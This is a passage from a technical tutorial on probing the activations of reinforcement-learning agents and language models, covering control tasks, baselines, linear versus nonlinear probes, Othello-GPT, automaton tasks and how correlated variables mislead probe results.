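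Low selectivity doesn't show that the variable is missing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because the best model for them only memorizes.

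High selectivity helps to rule out memorization, but it doesn't show that the network encodes the variable. A probe on the raw observation can be highly selective too, and so can one that infers the variable from a correlated one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the network genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion. The other baselines are still necessary. Allchin, for example, used a control task alongside the majority-class baseline.

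In reinforcement learning, the researcher has to choose which situations count as the same, and those situations must occur in both the training and test episodes. If each maze has a random label and the test mazes are new, no probe can do better than chance on the control task, so the selectivity is just the gain over guessing.

The researcher can also train the probe on shuffled labels. Shuffling them across all steps gives the same situation a different label each time, so nothing the probe memorizes helps on new data. Its test score should be about as good as guessing the mean, or worse if it overfits. A clearly better score is a sign of an error in the code or the data split. For a variable that stays fixed within an episode, it is more useful to swap labels between whole episodes, so that every step of one episode gets the value from another. If the probe still beats guessing, it is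 probably recognizing episodes that appear in both the training and the test data.

Shuffling labels within groups keeps one known pattern and destroys the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by reading the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an agent, shuffling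 labels among steps with the same step number would show whether a probe detects more than the step number.

### Choosing a baseline for the variable

When a variable is visible in the observation, the natural baseline is a probe on the raw observation, though a probe on the network's activations may be unable to beat it. Comparing with an untrained network then helps to show whether training preserved the variable. If the probe on the activations scores well below the one on the observation, the layers have discarded the variable or made it harder to recover with a weighted sum.

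The current observation is too weak a baseline for a remembered variable, because by definition it doesn't contain that variable. A probe on it mainly shows whether something else in view, such as the agent's own position, predicts the variable. An untrained recurrent network is a more demanding baseline, as the step-number probes on Reveron-Fonseca's agents showed. A probe on the last several observations, concatenated, is also useful because it shows how much a simple record of recent inputs would provide. All of these scores should cover only the steps on which the variable is out of view.

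When a probe predicts a future variable, the input baseline should use as much of the input as the activations depend on, because the observation may be enough to predict much of what a competent agent will do. Conditional probing then shows what the activations add to that baseline. The baseline should also include the action the agent has just chosen. The activations usually encode that action, and an agent that steps to the right will often be further right five steps later, whether or not it has planned that far ahead.

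## When the variable is present but a linear probe cannot read it

A linear probe can fail to beat guessing the mean even when the activations determine the variable exactly, so its failure doesn't prove that the network lacks the variable. Reading the variable may require a calculation that a weighted sum can't do. The researcher may also have probed the wrong layer, chosen awkward coordinates, penalized the weights too heavily or recorded too little data.

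### A product and an angle

Suppose the grid has a colored key and a locked door, and the key opens the door only if their colors match. One hidden unit, a, is +1 when the key is red and −1 when it is blue. Another unit, b, does the same for the door. The four color combinations are equally common. The task variable is y = ab, which is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

A linear probe predicts w₁a + w₂b + c, and its expected squared error is

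E(ab − w₁a − w₂b − c)² = 1 + w₁² + w₂² + c².

The squares of a, b and ab are always 1, and every cross term averages to zero. For example, E(ab·a) = E(b) = 0. The error is smallest when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, so the best linear probe always predicts the mean. Its R² is 0, and more data would not raise it.

Yet a and b together determine y. A probe with two hidden units of its own recovers it perfectly, because

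ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested a version of this with two such features mixed into 64 activations. A linear probe trained to detect whether the features were equal had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, which is about chance. A probe that also used products of activations scored 100%.

The linear probe's score also depends on which steps are recorded. If the key is red in 90% of them, the mean of a is 0.8, and the door's color alone is usually enough to predict ab. The best weight on b is then E(ab·b) = 0.8, and R² rises to 0.64 although the network hasn't changed.

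An angle causes a milder failure. Suppose an agent can face any direction, with every heading θ between −π and π equally likely, and the network stores the heading perfectly in two units, cos θ and sin θ. The variance of θ is π²/3. The cosine is no use to a linear probe for θ, because it is the same for θ and −θ. For the sine,

E(θ sin θ) = (1/2π) ∫ θ sin θ dθ = (1/2π) [sin θ − θ cos θ] = 1,

with both the integral and the bracket taken from −π to π. The variance of the sine is 1/2, so its best weight is 1/(1/2) = 2. The prediction, 2 sin θ, has a variance of 2, and

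R² = 2/(π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The probe's typical error in predicting the heading is 65°, compared with 104° for guessing the mean. The errors are largest near the jump from 180° to −180°; for a heading of 179°, the probe predicts 2°. Probes for the cosine and sine of the heading each need a single weight of 1 and have an R² of 1, and their two outputs give the exact angle.

An R² of 0.61 could easily be mistaken for a partial encoding. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports that ridge probes on some world models recovered the position of a pushed block fairly well but its orientation poorly. If those probes predicted the raw angle, that choice of coordinate could explain part of the low orientation scores. It can't easily explain why one model scored better on orientation than the others, since the target was the same for all of them.

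### Othello-GPT

The product problem came up in Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They gave it no board or rules, but after training on random games, its top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. They then used its 512 activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried both linear probes and MLP probes, which had one hidden layer. The table shows the lowest error rate across layers.

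| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| MLP | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the network and the linear probe but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

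If mine and black to move are coded as +1, and yours and white to move as −1, a disc is black exactly when the product of the two codes is +1. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin found that a linear probe on a retrained copy of the network could also read whose turn it was, with over 99% accuracy. Linear probes could therefore read both factors but not their product. The 75% accuracy for black and white fits this. About half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognized empty squares and guessed the color of every disc would be right 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75% of the time.

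A player without a legal move has to pass, so you can't always tell from the move number whose turn it is. Baldwin relabeled each board using the player who was about to move.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses this code. They added the probe's vectors to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which used the MLP probe.

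An agent that turns as it moves can cause the same difficulty. Its activations might encode the goal as three tiles ahead and two to the right. A linear probe could read these offsets but not the goal's column on the map, because computing the column requires multiplying the offsets by functions of the agent's heading. The linear probe for Memory Maze's walls may have failed for a similar reason. To check for this, one can try labels relative to the map, the agent and the current player, then confirm the best of them on new episodes.

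### An invertible scramble

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that a linear probe can fail to read a state from a nonlinear code that preserves all of it. They used CartPole, a simulation in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. Five numbers describe its state: the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the velocities of the cart and pole. They multiplied these numbers by three 5 by 5 matrices in turn, shrinking any negative results to a fifth of their size after the first and second multiplications.

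Each step is reversible, because a matrix of this kind has an inverse and multiplying the negative numbers by 5 restores them. The scrambled numbers therefore still determine the state, and there is no doubt about this because the test involved no learned network. A linear probe decoded the state poorly, while an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 64 units kept an R² of 1.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore used MLP probes for their main results. They studied three world models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on CartPole, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, training each model either on the true state or on images. They report each probe's error as a percentage of the shuffled-target control's error, so a score near 100% means that the activations did not help the probe predict the variable.

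Errors for positions and angles were between 0 and 7% in most conditions and differed little between models trained on states and models trained on images. Errors for velocities were between 3 and 22%, and were consistently higher for models trained on images. If root-mean-square errors shrink in the same proportion, an error of 7% corresponds to an R² of about 0.995 and an error of 22% to about 0.95, so even the velocities were largely recoverable.

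Velocity is harder to read because a single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving. Cutting the input of two image-based CartPole models from three frames to one raised the velocity error from about 11% to 130%, which was worse than the control. Supplying the true velocities during training and encoding lowered it to between 1 and 2%. A stronger probe could not have read velocity from the one-frame models, because their input did not contain it.

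A nonlinear code can also hinder the system that has to use it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained LeWM on CartPole states scrambled with zero to three matrices, with a nonlinear step included from two matrices onward. LeWM's controller solved the task only with zero or one matrix. With two, it failed even though the MLP probe's position error was still only a little over 1.5%.

### A language model's map of a grid

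A large gap between MLP and linear probes can also come from how the researcher sets up the prediction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a grid with walls and a goal, and asked it to choose one move at a time. They recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. The probes took these activations and the (x, y) coordinates of one cell and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid.

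MLP probes were right about 70% of the time, with a best of 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, while linear probes reached 39.1%. The MLP probe's map was blurred. It labeled the true goal cell correctly in 83 to 99% of cases but also marked neighboring cells as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on 15 by 15 grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

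The linear probe's failure is weak evidence for that, because this setup would defeat it even if the model's code were linear. Its log-odds for "goal" against "open floor" have the form

w·h + ux + vy + b.

As in Memory Maze, the coordinates only add a term to the linear probe's output. This term, ux + vy, is the only part that differs between the cells of a grid, and u and v are the same for all grids. The probe therefore cannot score the top left corner highest on one grid and the bottom right corner highest on another, even if two of the activations were exactly the goal's column and row. To locate a goal at (p, q), it would need a score such as −(x − p)² − (y − q)², which contains the products xp and yq. An MLP probe can approximate these products.

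A fairer test would use one linear probe for the goal's column and another for its row, or a separate probe for each cell, as in the Othello studies. Arghal and colleagues did run a simpler comparison for the distance to the goal, which doesn't involve cell coordinates. The linear probe's R² was 0.42 before the model reasoned and 0.47 afterward, while the MLP probe's was 0.40 before and 0.36 afterward. The MLP probe had slightly smaller absolute errors, but on R² there was no sign that this variable needed a nonlinear readout.

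### Wrong place, faint signal, too little data

Some failures have simpler causes than a nonlinear code. The variable may be in another layer, which can be checked by probing every layer. In Othello-GPT, the linear probe's accuracy for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.9% at the input to 99.6% six layers later, and its F1 score for which discs the last move had flipped rose from 75 to 97 over five layers. The map in GPT-OSS-20B was clearest at the middle of the three layers that Arghal and colleagues probed.

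The variable may also be readable at a different moment. The MLP probe's accuracy on the map was 75% before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about its move and 60% afterward. For a variable that changes during an episode, a researcher can shift the labels by one or more steps in each direction and refit the probe. If the probe does best at a nonzero shift, that suggests a recording error or a network that computes the variable late. If the activations have positions, such as board squares or prompt words, a probe that reads several positions at once can find information that a single-position probe misses.

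A ridge penalty can suppress a signal with low variance. Suppose two units hold u + 0.01y and u − 0.01y, where y is the task variable, u is unrelated to it, and both have a variance of 1. The difference between the units gives y exactly, but only with weights of 50 and −50, which the penalty discourages. With n steps and a penalty of λ, the probe predicts ky instead of y, where

k = 0.0002n/(0.0002n + λ), and R² = 1 − (1 − k)².

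For 5,000 steps, R² is 0.9999 at λ = 0.01, 0.75 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 100. Standardizing doesn't help, since each unit already has a variance of about 1. The remedy is to try penalties over several orders of magnitude on held-out episodes.

Keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most can remove the variable's signal entirely. In a simulation, Lee and Kondor reduced two sets of artificial activations this way and transferred probes between them. The transferred probes were 99.6% accurate when the activations contained no unrelated signals, but only 57.3% accurate when they contained 56 dimensions of unrelated signals (chance is 50%). Accuracy stayed at 99% with a method that kept the directions the probes used.

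Too little data can hide even a strong signal. If the best weighted sum of 128 activations explains half of the variance, the formula for overfitting from unrelated activations extends to

expected test R² ≈ 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 128/(n − 130)).

The probe's test score is −0.41 with 200 independent samples, 0.33 with 500 and 0.49 with 10,000. A researcher can refit the probe on increasing numbers of episodes and see whether the test score is still rising. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge.

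### The dispute over stronger probes

MLP probes can find variables that linear probes miss, but researchers disagree about what their success means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends always using the probe that performs best, however complex it is. For any probe,

H(y) − (expected cross-entropy of the probe) ≤ I(h; y),

so a better probe gives a closer estimate of how much information the activations contain about the variable. If the question is only whether the information is there, this argument is hard to fault.

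A powerful probe may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes between what is "computable from" activations and what they encode. If a layer merely copied the walls of a maze, a large enough MLP probe could work out the shortest path from them, even though the agent never did. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves an extreme version of this problem for a related method, which matches a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. If the matching can be arbitrarily nonlinear, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be matched to any network. In its experiments, the matches were nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and they held on new data.

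The usual check is to train the same strong probe on the baselines. Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP reduced the probe's error from 20.4% to 1.7% on the trained network, but only from 26.7% to 25.4% on an untrained one. The untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, so if the MLP had been computing the board from the moves, it should have done much better there.

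A random-network baseline is evidence against the claim that the probe did everything, but it can't rule out that the probe did the last step. Othello-GPT's activations encoded whether a piece belonged to the current player and whose turn it was. The MLP probe could multiply these two factors to get the piece's color, so it could succeed even if the network never computed black and white. The baseline can't detect this, because the network acquired both factors through training.

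Arghal and colleagues used a different check on probes that predicted the model's next ten moves: they compared probes of different sizes. They argue that larger probes should have done better if the probes were solving the maze themselves, but probes with four layers did not consistently beat those with two. Overfitting could also explain this result, since the probes were trained on only 3,000 runs.

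Limiting how a probe can combine activations reduces both problems. For a layer of 128 units, a probe that can use every product of two activations has 8,385 weights, while one that adds a single product of two weighted sums to a linear probe has 387. Lee and Kondor tested both kinds on whether a verb agrees in number with its subject, a matching problem like the key and the door. Their inputs were 60 scores from linear probes on three language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, linear probes scored between 0.73 and 0.76, probes with all products between 0.82 and 0.87, and probes with one product between 0.90 and 0.96. The probes with all products were almost perfect on their training data, so they had overfitted.

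*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes judging probes by both accuracy and complexity instead of fixing one kind of probe in advance. This seems the most useful approach for agents. If a linear probe fails but adding the product of two quantities is enough to make it succeed, the researcher learns which two quantities the network keeps separate. If only a large MLP succeeds, the conclusion depends much more on the baselines.

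*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a maze-solving network and found that MLP probes beat linear ones by up to 17.4 percentage points on one of its two internal states, mostly when predicting whether cells connected the start to the goal. But MLP probes also make interventions harder, because they have no single direction that a researcher can remove from the activations to test whether the network uses the variable.

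A stronger probe can fail too. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vectors worked although the model's own output layer could not read the answer from the activations. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of these. It failed in the other five, but later layers may compute the answer there, so the failure doesn't show whether the activations already contained it.

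When a linear probe and an MLP probe both fail, a nonlinear code is a less likely explanation. Allchin tried an MLP probe on agents that seemed not to have learned the state of their task, and it also failed in 103 of the 106 cases where the linear probe had failed.

### Failure just before the output

A failed linear probe shows that no weighted sum of that layer's activations recovers the variable, at least in the coordinates and on the data the researcher used. If the probe fails in an early layer, the researcher can conclude little about the agent, because later layers can apply nonlinear steps. A failure matters most in the last hidden layer, when the agent's policy and value outputs are weighted sums of that layer's activations.

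If the best linear probe there has a given R², no weighted sum of the activations can have a correlation with the variable above √R². This limit applies to the agent's value estimate and to the log-odds between any two of its moves. If R² is 0.04, for instance, none of these correlations can exceed 0.2.

In the key and door example, the cap is zero. If the last layer contained only a and b, the value estimate would be the same on average for matches and mismatches. When choosing between opening the door and waiting, the agent could be right for at most three of the four color combinations. It could get all four right only if an earlier layer computed the match, and a linear probe on the last layer would then find it.

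Lee and Kondor give another reason for using linear probes. They prove that if two networks always produce the same output scores, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear transformation, plus a constant shift if the outputs have bias terms. A linear probe can then read any variable equally well from either layer. The proof requires at least as many independent outputs as activations. A language model with a large vocabulary can meet this requirement, but the grid agent has only five outputs for 128 activations. Two such agents could therefore behave identically even if a linear probe can read a variable from one and not the other.

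Even in the last layer, the agent may depend on the variable in another form, as the Pong agent perhaps did. A quantity closer to the agent's decision may therefore be a better target for a probe of that layer.

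## When the variable is absent: not needed, or never learned

Sometimes a probe fails because the activations lack the variable, so stronger probes, other layers and more data don't help. The observations or the architecture may have made the variable impossible to encode, training may have failed to find it, or the agent may be able to act well without it. A probe's loss can be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other measurements.

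### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a probe can't find the goal's column in the grid agent when the goal is outside the window. If the agent has no recurrent layer, it can't remember the goal, so more training would not have helped. If it has one, it could have remembered the goal but may never have learned to. And if every floor tile had an arrow pointing toward the goal, the agent could collect every reward by following the arrows, without storing the column.

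A supervised capacity check tests whether the network could have encoded the variable. The researcher trains all the weights of a fresh copy of the agent's architecture to predict the variable from the same kind of observations. If it predicts well on new episodes, the observations and the architecture are sufficient for encoding the variable. A poor score is weaker evidence that they are insufficient, because the supervised training may have been inadequate. In one of Allchin's tasks, based on the checksum in EAN barcodes, the network seemed unable to learn the state from 10,000 training samples but predicted it perfectly after 104,000.

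The researcher can also compare the agent's reward with the maximum achievable. An agent that earns the maximum without the variable doesn't need it, at least in the situations tested. If the reward is well below the maximum, the cause may be the missing variable or a poor policy.

It also helps to repeat the probe on random play, since the agent's own rollouts can distort the score in either direction.

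In experiments by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, foraging agents did not seem to learn their position from reward alone. The standard agents had an extra output trained to predict position relative to the starting point, using a squared-error loss alongside the usual reinforcement-learning loss. Without this extra loss, ridge probes for past and future positions fell to chance. The standard agents had learned position, so the observations and architecture were sufficient for learning it. Position also seemed useful in large arenas, where agents trained without the extra loss did worse. They did no worse in small arenas, where they may not have needed it.

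These probes were all linear, so a nonlinear code remains possible. Probes on the standard agents could read positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but the researchers had trained those agents to encode their current position. Given this result, the success of those probes is weak evidence that reward alone leads to such a code.

### A task with a known hidden state

Allchin applied all of these checks to tasks small enough to solve exactly. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it receives symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1 and the states are "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, the time left and whether it controls the current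 step, but it never sees the state. Its reward is 1 if the number of 1s is even at the end and 0 otherwise.

The best achievable success rate follows from working backward from the end. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left, if the agent plays as well as possible. Then

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is a winning state and 0 if not,

V(q, r) = p · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

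where p is the chance that the agent controls a step and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. With one step left in the parity task, an agent that controls the step and knows the parity always wins, while a random symbol wins half the time. From either state, the chance is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and it stays at 0.75 however many steps are left. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin reports every reward as a share of the optimum in this way.

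As a supervised check, Allchin trained networks to predict the state from random play. A GRU reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A network that saw only a window of recent symbols was at chance on long sequences, and a transformer was about at chance on long parity sequences, with a score of 0.54. So if a GRU agent lacks the state, the cause is neither its architecture nor its observations.

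Allchin next trained GRU agents on reward with either A2C, a basic actor-critic method, or PPO, a stronger one that uses each batch of episodes several times while limiting how much the policy can change. With each method, credit was either broadcast, so that every step received the full final reward, or discounted, so that earlier steps received less. The second task in the table treats the symbols as a binary number and rewards the agent if the number is divisible by 3, so the state is the remainder. The probe gap is the linear probe's accuracy minus that of the majority guess, and it can be at most about 0.46 for parity and 0.60 for the remainder.

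| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Remainder: reward | Remainder: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With A2C and broadcast credit, the agents earned about as much as random play and the probe found almost nothing. The same network had learned the state perfectly from labels, so the failure came from training on reward. Allchin concludes that the optimizer mattered more than the credit method. This is clear for parity, where PPO raised the gap by 0.12 or 0.18 and changing the credit method moved it by at most 0.07. For the remainder, the conclusion depends on which runs are compared. With discounted credit, PPO's gap was only 0.06 higher than A2C's,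 while discounting had raised A2C's gap by 0.13. Each figure averages five runs that varied widely.

More training can help if the agent has not had enough. Allchin ran A2C with broadcast credit for five times as long, with ten runs per task. On the remainder task, the reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, the reward stayed at 0.67 and the gap at 0.02. The two failures would have looked alike if training had stopped at its original length.

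### Why some states are hard to learn from reward

The parity agents may have had trouble because the final reward depends very little on early actions. If the environment draws any later symbol at random, and the agent's later choices don't respond to it, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent did before. An early action then affects the reward only if the agent controls every later step. With ten steps to go, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. In the remainder tasks, by contrast, each random symbol only about halves the influence of the current state on the chance of success. Allchin offers this only as a possible mechanism, because an agent that responds to later symbols can avoid the problem.

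Both tasks are permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Differences caused by early symbols therefore never disappear, and the agent usually has to keep a running tally. In other automata, some symbols merge states, so a few recent symbols may be enough to determine the current state.

To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. The supervised check succeeded on these automata. In the table, the state counts as missing if the probe's average rescaled accuracy was below 0.5, and a task counts as solved if the probe found the state and the reward was at least 0.85.

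| Type of automaton | Number | State missing | State found, low reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The state was missing in 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. Being a permutation automaton is therefore a useful warning sign, but other automata aren't necessarily easy. The percentages also depend on the sample, because Allchin deliberately included many automata of a hard type that makes up only about 1% of suitable random ones.

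Of the 106 automata with a missing state, 102 still failed when probed on random play instead of the agents' own rollouts. Ten others also failed, having passed earlier only because the agents' rollouts inflated their scores.

The agents might also have ignored differences between states that didn't affect the reward. To check this, Allchin merged states that had the same optimal value and the same best actions at every number of remaining steps, then scored the probes on the merged states. This changed the target for 28 automata, but all 106 failures remained. The test may still separate states that an agent could safely treat alike.

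Agents rarely earned high reward when the probe failed to find the state. Among the 106 failures, the median reward was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. Those two agents may have found a shortcut, or the probe may have tested for more detail than good play requires. The state may also be only partly missing, because a rescaled accuracy just under 0.5 counts as a failure even though the probe found nearly half of what it could have.

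The opposite also happened: in a planning gap, the agent encodes the variable but still plays poorly. In a task that rewards the agent if the sequence ends with 1000, the agent encoded how much of the pattern it had completed, with a probe gap of 0.62, but its reward was only 0.41. Across nine tasks with rewards at least 0.25 below the optimum, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

When an agent never learned the state, changing the observations can help. In a task based on remainders after division by 5, Allchin added a symbol that revealed the state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.38. The network was the same size, but the state had become easier to learn.

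### Differences that good behavior doesn't require

Researchers have long studied which states an agent can treat as the same, a subject called state abstraction. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, proposed a criterion that *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarizes roughly as grouping states with the same optimal action. A stricter criterion uses Q*(h, a), the best return the agent can expect after history h if it takes action a. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, give it in this form for an encoder φ, the part of the network that turns a history into activations:

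if φ(h₁) = φ(h₂), then Q*(h₁, a) = Q*(h₂, a) for every action a.

An encoder that meets this condition keeps everything needed to predict returns, but may discard the rest. Ni and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can produce such an encoder as a by-product of learning values. An encoder that can predict future observations and rewards also meets the condition, but an encoder can meet it without being able to predict both. An agent can therefore estimate values perfectly without encoding the whole state.

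If a layer has identical activations for every state in a group, a probe can at best predict the group's mean of y. As with the two grid levels, its R² is at most the variance of the group means divided by Var(y).

Suppose the grid agent sees the whole board and always moves sideways before moving up or down. The table shows what linear probes could recover at the start of an episode if a layer kept only the best move, or only the distance from the goal. The last column uses rescaled accuracy, and the other two columns use R².

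| What the layer keeps | Goal's column | Distance from goal | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move only | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best move shows whether the goal is to the left, to the right or in the same column. The average goal column in these cases is 2.7, 6.3 and 4.5 respectively, and predicting the column with these averages gives the R² of 0.37. The distance gives no information about the column because every layout has an equally likely mirror image at the same distance. An agent with both a policy and a value output could perform perfectly with just the best move and the distance. If its last layer held these two quantities in separate units, a probe for the goal's column would still have an R² of only 0.37.

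A recurrent agent also has to keep what it will need later. In the parity task, every action has the same expected return until the last step, whether the count is even or odd. An encoder could merge the even and odd states on all earlier steps and still meet the condition on Q*, but a recurrent agent that did so would have lost the parity when it needed it at the last step. The memory is therefore a better place to look for such a variable than a later layer that only computes the current values.

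Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested directly whether training removes unneeded variables. Their agents learned to estimate the return of each action in a T-shaped maze, where the first observation shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. The researchers added randomly drifting numbers, which the agents could observe with noise but which had no effect on the task. They then estimated the mutual information between the activations and what an ideal observer would know about each variable.

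During training, the activations' information about the agent's position and the correct turn increased, while their information about the drifting numbers decreased. Both trends continued long after the agents had reached the best policy. Mutual information also counts what is encoded nonlinearly, so a change from a linear to a nonlinear code can't explain the decrease, although the estimates are imperfect. With four drifting numbers, the activations still contained more information about the numbers than about the variables that mattered, partly because the numbers were so unpredictable. Being able to decode a variable is therefore poor evidence that the agent needs it.

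### Two agents that merge different states

How an agent learns may also affect what it discards. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents on a maze in which reaching the goal takes six choices between two branches. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. The other used PPO, which trains the policy directly and learns values to help with that training. Their networks had the same architecture up to the output layers, and both agents learned to solve the maze.

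The researchers used cosine similarity instead of probes. They recorded the activations for every state, subtracted the mean and measured the similarity between pairs of states. It is 1 if two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They compared two kinds of pairs. The two states in a symmetric pair are equivalent once the moves are relabeled, as in a mirror image, so they have the same value. The states in the other pairs simply have the same best action.

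In the DQN agent, symmetric states had similar activations and states with the same best action generally did not. In the PPO agent it was the other way around. This difference is meaningful because the two groupings overlap little. Of all pairs, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% had the same best action, but only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also symmetric.

DQN also learns from stored past experience, while PPO uses fresh rollouts. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns values from fresh rollouts. On a smaller maze, its activations resembled those of DQN, which suggests that the objective matters more than the data source. The evidence from other games is less clear. In CartPole, both DQN and PPO had similar activations for states in which they chose the same action,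 but only DQN had similar activations for mirrored states. In Pong, the DQN agent's activations for mirrored states were only slightly more similar than the baseline.

The following predictions about probe losses in each maze agent are inferred from these similarities. A probe for distance from the goal should do relatively well on the DQN agent, because symmetric states are equally far from the goal. A probe for the agent's exact position should do worse, because it has to distinguish mirrored branches. On the PPO agent, a probe for the next move should do well, while probes for distance and exact position would both have to separate states that the network represents similarly.

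But the actual losses could be small. Suppose the activations for two states are u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, yet a weighted sum along v separates them perfectly. The DQN agent must preserve some differences of this kind, because 38% of the symmetric pairs require different actions. Fitting probes for position, distance and the next move to both agents would show how much information each has discarded.

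## What a low loss does not show

A probe can beat every baseline and still lead to a wrong conclusion about the agent. It may have found another variable that correlates with its target in the recorded data. Or the activations may encode the target without the agent using it to choose its actions.

### Two variables that change together

Suppose the grid agent sees the whole board and always starts in the top left corner, in row 0 and column 0, and the simulator puts the goal somewhere in rows 1 to 3. The researcher probes the activations at the first step of each episode for the goal's column, g. If the goal is v rows down, its distance from the agent is

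d = g + v.

The variance of g is 8.25 and the variance of v is only 2/3, so the variance of d is 8.92. Suppose the layer has a unit equal to d and contains nothing else about the goal. A linear probe on that unit predicts the goal's column with

R² = Cov(g, d)² / (Var(g)·Var(d)) = 8.25/8.92 = 0.93.

The probe's prediction is typically off by 0.8 columns, although the layer doesn't encode the column at all. Testing on new episodes from the same corner would not reveal the mistake, because those episodes contain the same correlation. The researcher can break the correlation by placing the agent and the goal on random tiles anywhere on the board. The table shows the R² of probes fitted to each kind of data.

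| What the layer encodes | Column, fixed start | Distance, fixed start | Column, random starts | Distance, random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal's column | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance from goal | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the fixed start, the two probes' scores differ by only 0.07, which a little noise in the activations could hide. With random starts, one probe succeeds and the other fails completely.

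Refitting the probe shows what the activations contain. To find out what the original probe relied on, the researcher keeps its weights and tests it on the new data. On the layer that encodes only distance, its R² falls to about −1.1, because its predictions still vary but no longer follow the column.

An agent that always started in the corner during training may behave oddly when it starts elsewhere, so it is safer to move it only one or two tiles and leave the goal in place. If the probe then predicts a different column for the goal, its prediction depends on something other than the goal's location.

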